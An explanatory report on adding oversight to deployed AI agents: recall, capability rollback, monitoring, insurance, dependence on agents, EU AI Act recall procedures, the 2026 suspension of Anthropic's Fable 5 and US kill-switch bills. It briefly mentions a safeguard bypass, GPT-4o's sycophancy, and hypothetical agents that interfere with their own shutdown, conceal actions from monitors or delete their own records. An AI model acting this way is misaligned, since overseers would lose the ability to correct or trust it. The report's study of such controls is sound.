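# Adding oversight to AI agents already in wide use

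## What a deployed AI agent consists of, and four ways to act on it later

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. Businesses and individuals now use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. Many went into service without any way for outsiders to observe, stop or correct them. A retrofit is a safeguard added to a system already in use, and the four main candidates for agents are recall, capability rollback, mandatory monitoring and insurance. How far each can be applied depends on which parts an agent has and who holds them.

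The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a workable test in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. It counts a system as an agent when the model itself chooses the steps and tools instead of following a fixed script. Such a system works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, takes in the result and adjusts the plan, until it has finished the task or needs a person. For example, an agent can pay an invoice that a chatbot could only summarise.

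### The layers of an agent

A hypothetical agent pays a firm's supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop) sends the model text containing the firm's instructions, the invoice and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with text proposing a step, such as looking up the purchase order in the accounting system. The harness checks the proposal against its rules, carries out the step with the firm's login, and sends the result back to the model. After several rounds, the model proposes a payment. The harness then either sends the instruction to the bank or holds it until someone in the finance department approves it.

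The model only produces text, and other software turns that text into action. This makes it easier to add safeguards later, because a check on payments, for example, can go into the harness or the bank's own systems without changing the model. For the same reason, the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) places approvals and interruptions in the harness.

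The table below splits the invoice agent into six layers. The developer makes the model or the agent, and the deployer uses it in its own organisation or product.

| Layer | What it does in the invoice agent | Who usually controls it | Who could change it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the invoice and proposes each step | The developer, or whoever holds a downloaded copy | The developer, if the model runs on machines it controls; otherwise the holder of the copy |
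| Harness | Runs the loop, applies limits, passes proposals to tools | Whoever built the agent: the developer, a software vendor or the deployer | The builder, through a software update |
| Tools | Accounting system, email, the bank's payment interface | Often outside companies | The tool's supplier, which can narrow or refuse requests |
| Credentials | Logins and keys that let the agent use the tools | The deployer issues them; the bank or other supplier accepts them | Either side can revoke them |
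| Memory | Stored notes on suppliers and earlier payments | The deployer, or the company that stores the notes for it | Whoever holds the store |
| Deployer's settings | Payment limits, approval rules, choice of tools | The deployer | The deployer, within what the product allows |

One company rarely holds all six. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a typical division for agents on rented servers, in which the cloud company runs the machines, the model's developer controls the model, tool suppliers run their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data.

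Deployers have more control over an agent than the attention paid to models suggests. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the deployer selects the models and tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials. A firm can therefore make a well-behaved model dangerous by giving it an account with no payment limit, and can remove most of that danger by taking the account away. The firm usually cannot inspect the model, which is one reason why Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe an agent that a business builds on another company's platform as a joint product of the two companies.

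Revoking an agent's credentials may not be enough if it has handed parts of its work to sub-agents, which are helpers it starts for a single piece of a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that sub-agents may have their own memories and credentials. A sub-agent could then still make payments after the main agent's login is revoked. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity and that one central system issue and track these identities. A firm that did this would at least have a list of what to switch off.

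The harness also affects how capable an agent is. Liu recounts a demonstration on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in which GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 95.1% once engineers ran it in a loop. Because the problems are short and GPT-3.5 is an early OpenAI model, the size of this gain doesn't predict how much a harness would help an agent that processes invoices. Still, a vendor or a deployer can make an agent far more capable, or less capable, by changing the harness after release, even if the developer changes nothing.

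### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters that determine its output) and run the model themselves.

Whoever hosts a model has considerable control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer who hosts its own model can still monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools as an agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

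*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o as an example. After release, outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could restore the earlier version for every user at once. If OpenAI had published the weights, the faulty version would have stayed on every machine that had downloaded it.

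Fixes face the same obstacle. A host can roll out a fix to everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will install one (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Removing the files from a public website does not help much either, since other people may already have saved or reposted them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) excludes open-source models from its framework for restricting models after release because such restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

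Developers can still get some indirect information about downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they watch for abuse on comparable hosted systems and monitor modified versions that people post publicly, but concedes that this does not close the gap in visibility. If the invoice agent's model showed a fault among hosted customers, that would be a warning about downloaded copies of the model, even if nobody outside could see those copies fail.

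Part of the appeal of open weights for deployers is that the developer cannot reach their copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers among the benefits of open weights. A firm with its own copy does not lose its agent when a supplier has an outage or discontinues the product. The copy can still be controlled, because the firm can switch it off and the firm's bank can refuse its payments. In a middle case, a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for its customers. The company can cut off their access, but they can take the same weights to another host.

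### Four functions of oversight

Overseeing a deployed agent involves four functions: seeing what it does, stopping it, correcting it, and compensating those it harms. An organization may be able to do one but not another. For example, a bank may be able to block an agent's payments without knowing why the agent made them, and a firm may have complete records of a fault that only its supplier can repair.

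Seeing what the invoice agent does requires records of which invoice it read, which tools it called, which account it paid and who, if anyone, approved the payment. IMDA treats logging and monitoring as a standard component of an agent, but cautions that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe. It advises organisations to ask those suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access history, and to consider an alternative or a narrower use if these are missing.

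Stopping can mean blocking one payment, suspending one firm's agent or shutting a model down for every customer. An interruption can also cause an agent to repeat actions, which Liu lists among the practical failures of long-running agents. For example, if someone halts the invoice agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, it may pay the supplier again when it restarts.

Correcting an agent means changing it so that the fault does not recur. The fault may lie outside the model, and changing the model would not fix a wrong bank account number in the agent's memory or a payment limit that the deployer had set too high.

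Repairing the software does not return money already sent to the wrong account; someone has to recover it. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. If that approval was missing or careless, the remaining remedy is compensation, which requires a party that will pay and records that show who lost what.

### Recall, withdrawal, rollback, monitoring and insurance

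The four measures serve these functions unequally. Withdrawal appears alongside them because it is easy to confuse with recall.

- Recall takes a product already in users' hands out of use, or requires its repair there. It serves stopping, and also correcting when a repair follows.
- Withdrawal ends further supply of a product. It stops new deployments only, so an agent that is already paying invoices carries on.
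- Capability rollback removes or limits some of what a deployed agent can do while leaving the rest in service. It serves stopping, for the one ability in question, and correcting.
- Mandatory monitoring is a legal duty to record what deployed agents do and to report serious incidents. It serves seeing, and it supplies the evidence on which people decide to stop, correct or compensate.
- Insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays for specified losses in return for a premium. It serves compensation directly, and can serve seeing and correcting if the insurer makes logs or payment limits a condition of cover.

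The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a hosted agent remotely would therefore count as a recall. The definition of recall does not include repair, which is what a car recall usually involves. A later amendment to *Article 3* did not change either definition.

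A "provider" includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A firm that assembles an invoice agent from downloaded weights may therefore be both provider and deployer. In that case, returning the system to its provider would mean returning it to the same firm, though disabling it would still have an effect.

Capability rollback has two forms, based on IMDA's distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Taking away the payment tool shrinks the action-space. The agent can still match invoices to orders, but a person has to pay them. Requiring approval for every payment above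 €5,000 leaves the tool in place but reduces autonomy.

### The invoice agent at 10,000 firms

Suppose 10,000 firms use the hypothetical invoice agent. One developer made both its model and its harness, and has published the model's weights. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

The developer hosts the whole agent for 7,000 firms. Another 2,000 use it inside an accounting product from another vendor, which runs its own harness and calls the developer's hosted model. The last 1,000 downloaded the weights and run the agent on their own machines.

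Suppose a weakness in the model causes the agent to accept new bank details for a known supplier from a forged invoice and pay the forger. All 10,000 firms have this weakness because they use the same model.

The developer can act alone for the 7,000 hosted firms. It can switch off payments the same afternoon and keep invoice matching running. If it kept the necessary records, it can also search them for payments to recently changed accounts.

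For the 2,000 firms on the accounting product, the developer by itself can only cut the vendor's access to the model, which disables the agent completely and perhaps other features of the product. To turn off only payments, the vendor has to update its harness. The evidence is also split, since the developer's servers handle the text that passes through the model, while the vendor and the banks know which payments went through. A careful response needs both the developer and the vendor, and a contract that says who does what would speed it up.

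The developer can publish a warning and corrected weights for the 1,000 firms that run their own copies, but it may not know who they are. Each firm has to hear of the problem, believe it and install the fix, and the corrected weights may not suit the work of a firm that has retrained its copy. The firms' banks could still block payments to newly changed accounts without needing to know which model produced the instruction.

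On these numbers, the developer alone can reach 70% of the firms with a precise fix, and the developer and vendor together can reach 90%. Those shares can change once someone intervenes. A firm that loses the hosted agent in the middle of a payment run could download the weights and keep running the agent, and the developer could then no longer reach that firm.

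## How dependence makes agents hard to withdraw

A firm that loses its hosted invoice agent will run a downloaded copy only if that is less trouble than doing without the agent. A technology is entrenched when removing it has become disruptive because people and other systems depend on it. A popular technology is not necessarily entrenched. If a weather app with millions of users disappeared, most of them would install another the same day. A payment agent in a few hundred hospitals could be much harder to remove if the hospitals had laid off the staff who used to pay the bills and no other agent worked with their accounting software. What users would lose if the agent stopped tomorrow, and how long they would need to recover, are better guides to entrenchment than the number of users.

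### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why control tends to come too late. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify a change. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

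Collingridge gave the example of the car. Designers could easily have changed it in 1908, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but the car is hard to change because so much else depends on it. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense.

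David Collingridge associated inflexible technologies, such as nuclear power, with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A hosted agent is hard to withdraw mostly because users have arranged jobs, habits and software around it, even though its developer can change it in an afternoon.

Later writers have found the dilemma too stark. Croy objects that foresight comes in degrees. In his example, nobody in 1990 could predict every effect of adopting electric cars, but people could forecast those effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of the car. He adds that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that a developer who could predict nothing would have no way to decide how much to spend on it.

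The historical record also counts against the strongest version of this argument. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how industrial democracies brought many environmental and safety risks under control over forty years, often after a delay. Regulators began to clean up cars, for example, only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. New technologies often carry familiar risks, which regulators already know how to handle. The article finds control harder where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose agents fit that description, although some of their faults involve familiar problems, such as forged invoices, which banks dealt with long before agents could pay them.

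*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". The distinction is especially blurred for agents because a developer can put a new model into an agent that thousands of firms already rely on. The agent is then as hard to remove as an established technology, even though the new model's faults are still unknown.

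### Four kinds of dependence

People can depend on an agent in four ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind | What it could look like | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Staff who paid invoices by hand have left or forgotten how | Output falls when the agent is off and stays low; staff do worse than before the firm adopted it |
| Technical | An accounting product and several other programs call the same model | A list of products that stop when the model goes, with the time each needs to move to another |
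| Emotional | Users treat a personal assistant as a friend | Users reject a replacement that does the same tasks, and give the relationship as their reason |
| Political | Vendors and customers have a stake in keeping the agent | Lobbying, exemptions, postponed deadlines, or a decision reversed after protest |

Surveys are weak evidence of operational dependence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), software engineers described what losing their language models would mean. One expected to be less productive and to take longer over some tasks, and another expected to lose time finding everything alone. Slower work is a real drawback, but neither engineer reported having lost the ability to do the job.

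People can depend on a model without knowing it. A firm, for example, may not know which model its accounting software calls. This technical dependence is also concentrated, since the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely largely on three model families. Switching models can be awkward even when both come from the same developer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI removed the continually updated version of GPT-4o from its programming interface in February 2026 without offering a fixed copy of it. Vendors that had tuned their products to that version had to adapt them to an older GPT-4o or a different model.

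Political dependence can outlast the other kinds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes regulators trying to catch up with products that already have economic and political interests committed to their growth. A vendor may lobby hard to keep an agent in use even when its customers could replace it in a week.

### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Taking a tool away and measuring what happens is the most direct test of operational dependence. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April.

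Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Austrian and French users' output after the ban from the change in Italian users' output over the same days. They found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

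The 50% figure is based on a narrow measure, the chance that a programmer published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader counts of their activity showed no significant change.

A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Users with newer accounts, whom they classed as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, but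 this effect then shrank. One possible reason for the increase is that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty.

Experienced users' chance of closing an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%. That is a large relative drop in a routine task, but the estimate is only weakly significant.

Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It also notes that such estimates may be too low because some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. If half the programmers had done so and lost no productivity, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 17.4% among the rest. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, adds that some of the programmers may never have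 used ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for these ways round the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on an index that Google scales to each country's own searches, and the rise averaged 21 points over the week. Searching for VPNs does not prove that people used them, and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. They found about 9% more Italian users of Tor bridges, which are unlisted, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network. Many employers forbid such tools, so a ban may restrict a firm's staff at work but hardly affect them at home.

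ChatGPT was less than six months old at the time, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available throughout. The mixed results suggest that programmers did not yet depend heavily on ChatGPT, though it was popular. That fits Collingridge's claim that early control is easy, but the studies cannot show how disruptive a ban would be after years of use, or after firms had stopped training people to work without AI.

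*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined a more recent case involving a much stronger model, Anthropic's Fable 5. It used the model's suspension in June 2026 to follow the same developers before, during and after they lost access, with other developers as the comparison. Access to Fable 5 had not increased the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they got merged per week. This result assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and merged changes are a rough measure of useful work. Still, it suggests that withdrawing one model can cause little disruption while people have others to use, though a fault shared by every leading model would leave them without that alternative.

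### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show emotional dependence more clearly. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an optional older model. The company announced a second retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

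*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 13% showed practical dependence, for example in a creative business built around the model, about 27% showed attachment to it as a companion, and some showed both. Complaints about losing the choice of model were associated with demands framed as users' rights, so the way OpenAI removed the model may have added to the anger.

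Wu covered the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or the relationship and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent alternative (a post could count under two reasons). Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Because Wu collected posts carrying the protest's own hashtag, these shares describe committed objectors and don't measure how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

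OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) reported much lower demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day by January. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since given users more control over the tone of newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April.

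The protest was larger the second time, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Dependence had delayed the withdrawal but not prevented it. Six months of overlap, two weeks' notice and better replacements probably made it easier for many users to leave. OpenAI may also have been more determined.

Users can also become attached to an agent because of the behaviour its developer wants to correct. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o in ChatGPT was mainly a conversational product. Users are unlikely to become as attached to an invoice agent, but they might to a personal assistant that also books travel and answers messages.

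### A rule for deciding when to withdraw

A simple rule is to withdraw an agent when H × T > C, where H is the expected harm per month from leaving it in use, T is the number of months until a fix arrives, and C is the total loss from going without the agent for that time.

Suppose a fault in an agent causes expected harm of $200 million a month and will take one month to fix. If withdrawing the agent until then costs $50 million, withdrawal is right because it saves $150 million on balance. If dependence has raised that cost to $400 million, withdrawal is wrong because it costs $200 million more than the harm it prevents, even though the fault is just as dangerous.

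The cost of withdrawal also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the $400 million consists of $300 million to switch to manual work and $100 million for each month without the agent. After the switch, each month of withdrawal costs $100 million but prevents $200 million of harm, so withdrawal is worthwhile if the fix will take more than three months. If switching costs $100 million and each month costs $300 million, withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents, however long the fix takes.

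H should include only the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If some firms move to downloaded copies with the same fault and 30% of the harm continues, withdrawing the agent for a month prevents only $140 million of the $200 million in harm. A withdrawal costing $150 million would then be a mistake, although it would look justified if H were the full $200 million. The VPN searches in Italy therefore matter for the rule as well as for measuring output.

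The rule adds up everyone's losses, but the party deciding may bear only some of them. Suppose withdrawal costs $50 million, all of it the developer's lost revenue. If the developer expects to pay only $20 million of the $200 million in harm, it saves $30 million by leaving the agent in service, while others lose $180 million. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual pattern, in which the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and private, and its harms delayed and collective.

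The developer can also make the opposite mistake. If withdrawing an agent costs customers $390 million and the developer only $10 million, the developer may switch it off to avoid its $20 million share of the harm, and customers would have good reason to object.

Withdrawing an agent harms the people who depend on it, and a regulator that ignored this harm could do more damage than the fault. But if the harm counts in full, a developer can protect a faulty agent from withdrawal by making it hard to leave, whether through incompatible file formats or a personality that users grow fond of. A regulator could count the harm when deciding whether to withdraw the agent and still charge the developer for the part it created.

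Expected harm doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be or whether it could be undone. A 1% chance of losing $20 billion over the month has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $200 million. If withdrawal costs $400 million, a rule that compares expected harm with that cost would keep the agent running in both cases. Yet nobody may be able to pay for a $20 billion loss, and no payment reverses a death or recalls leaked medical records. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a similar caveat to its own success stories, which is that late control works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible in the meantime.

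For such harms, the rule leaves out a benefit of temporary withdrawal, which is that investigators gain time to learn how serious the fault is while the worst outcome is still avoidable. The developer can usually switch the agent back on. However, Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too. The mere possibility of a severe mistake cannot justify doing whatever it takes to avoid it, so someone has to estimate how likely the mistake is. Withdrawal may also not be fully reversible, because customers who have moved to their own copies may keep using them.

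Deployers can reduce the cost of withdrawal in advance, for instance by regularly practising a manual procedure or testing a second model. Suppose this preparation would cut the cost from $400 million to $150 million. If a fault then appeared that would do $200 million of harm, the deployer would do best to withdraw, saving $50 million. With a 10% chance of such a fault each year, the preparation is worth $5 million a year. It would be worth considerably more if the fault instead carried a 1% chance of a $20 billion loss, and those who might suffer that loss would pay extra to avoid it because nobody could compensate them.

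## Recall of an AI model: who can order it, and what happened in June 2026

To take a dangerous agent out of service, a regulator needs the legal power to order a recall and someone who can carry out the order. The EU AI Act sets out who may order a recall and on what grounds. The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, when its government used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models and the company switched them off within hours.

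### The EU procedure

The provider has the first duty to recall a faulty AI system or withdraw it from further supply. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

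The legal category "high-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. An agent that pays supplier invoices would normally fall outside it, so Article 20 would not require the agent's provider to recall it.

National authorities can act if the provider does not. The European Commission's *Article 79* page gives the procedure:

1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
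2. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the company does too little in that time, the authority itself restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market.
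5. The Commission and other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system in their own markets too.

Fifteen working days, or three weeks, is a long time for an agent that makes payments every day, although an authority can set a shorter deadline. The test in Article 79 is whether the system complies with the Act, not whether it is dangerous. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply but are still dangerous.

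Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It lets the Commission request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

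The Act defines recall only for AI systems, not for models. Recalling a model might mean removing it from the developer's own service, from every product built on it, or both.

Articles 79 and 93 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 20 was due to apply from the same day, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Most of those rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products with their own safety laws start in August 2028. Until then, authorities can enforce little under Article 79 beyond the banned practices and some transparency duties, because most of the requirements do not yet apply. In late 2026, the Commission's power over models under Article 93 is therefore more useful than Article 79 for dealing with agents.

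### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public.

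At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for every user. Its older models stayed available.

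The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, Anthropic said that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, describes the wider concern behind the order. He traces a change of attitude in the Trump administration to April, when Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. The White House then ordered a voluntary programme to test models for such abilities before release, and senior officials considered compulsory licensing.

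Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Because the two products had the same underlying model, a serious hole in Fable 5's safeguards could have given any user the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. Officials could not be sure on 12 June how serious the hole was, and someone else might have found it while they checked.

Anthropic objected that the hole was narrow and had led to no known harm. It found in tests that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Quartz (2026) reported that, two days before the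 directive, Anthropic had published a framework in which it asked Congress to create such a power.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own assessment. Bullock objects that the government was caught by surprise and resorted to powers that were legally questionable, were not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He leaves open whether the order was wise.

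Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

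The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many. If Anthropic's view of the original problem is right, users lost some legitimate work so that the company could fix a flaw that posed little danger.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The suspension lasted 19 days, about six times as long as the models had been available before it.

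### What made the suspension easy

Anthropic could comply within hours because Fable 5 was a hosted model, so nobody had to trace its users or persuade them to bring anything in for repair. Many ordinary product recalls remain incomplete because those steps fail.

Hosting made the suspension fast. The suspension caused little disruption because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and could go back to the older models they had been using the week before. In the rule H × T > C, the cost of withdrawal, C, was about as low as it can be for a popular model. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government switched off a model that 10,000 firms had used to pay their invoices for two years.

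The government ordered a partial restriction, but Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones, so it had to cut off everyone. This problem would be more serious with an entrenched agent. A government can cut off some users but not others, or disable a single function, only if the developer has already built the necessary identity checks and separate controls.

Anthropic also obeyed the order while objecting to it. A developer that disputed the government's authority and kept its servers running would have forced officials to go to court, and a developer based abroad might have been out of their reach.

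### The 2026 proposals in Congress

In early June, the main bipartisan proposal in Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, contained no power to halt a model. It relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a revised version of the core of that draft in the US House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency. On the same day, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security and require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down.

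The third proposal was a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms, and the table below compares them with the two bills.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
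| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model interfering with its own shutdown | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes |
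| Remedies | Suspension or restriction of all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use | Anything proportionate, from suspending one account to full shutdown | Blocking release or use |
| How the developer can contest it | A hearing, then a court once the order is final | A petition to the Secretary, then a court | In court, before any block |

A purpose-built recall power needs a standard of evidence, a range of remedies, a way to appeal and conditions for the product's return.

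#### How much evidence to require

How much evidence officials should require before blocking a model depends on how much damage a fault could do while they wait for a court and how much the block would cost. Suppose a warning about a model has a 10% chance of being right, a real fault would do $2 billion of damage in the ten days a court needs to decide, and blocking the model for those ten days would cost $100 million. The expected cost of waiting is $200 million, so officials should block the model first, even though nine out of ten such orders will prove unnecessary. If the model is so widely relied on that a ten-day block would cost $1 billion, they should wait for the court.

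The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by requiring more evidence the longer an order lasts. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would expire within 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds for harm, but it would generally allow an order only after an incident. The report about Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because it described a weakness that nobody was known to have used for harm. But some of the bill's triggers involve no injury or financial loss, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism. An agent that deleted its own payment records could therefore meet the test before anyone had calculated the losses.

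Regulators would also need an agreed way to judge how serious a reported weakness is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It would score how far the weakness takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the weakness reported in June would have scored low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale but would have to do its own scoring, because developers benefit from low scores.

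#### Partial measures

The FRONTIER Act would allow an order limited to particular people, uses or means of access, or one that applied only while a specified safeguard was missing. The Secretary could have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request to Fable 5 and leave the rest of the service running. The company may not have been able to do so on 12 June, because it finished training the improved classifier only after the suspension had begun.

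The AI Kill Switch Act addresses that problem by requiring companies to prepare. They would have to be able to suspend individual accounts as well as whole systems. When writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Of the two bills, this one makes more provision for people who would be left without an agent, although the department would only have to consider these points.

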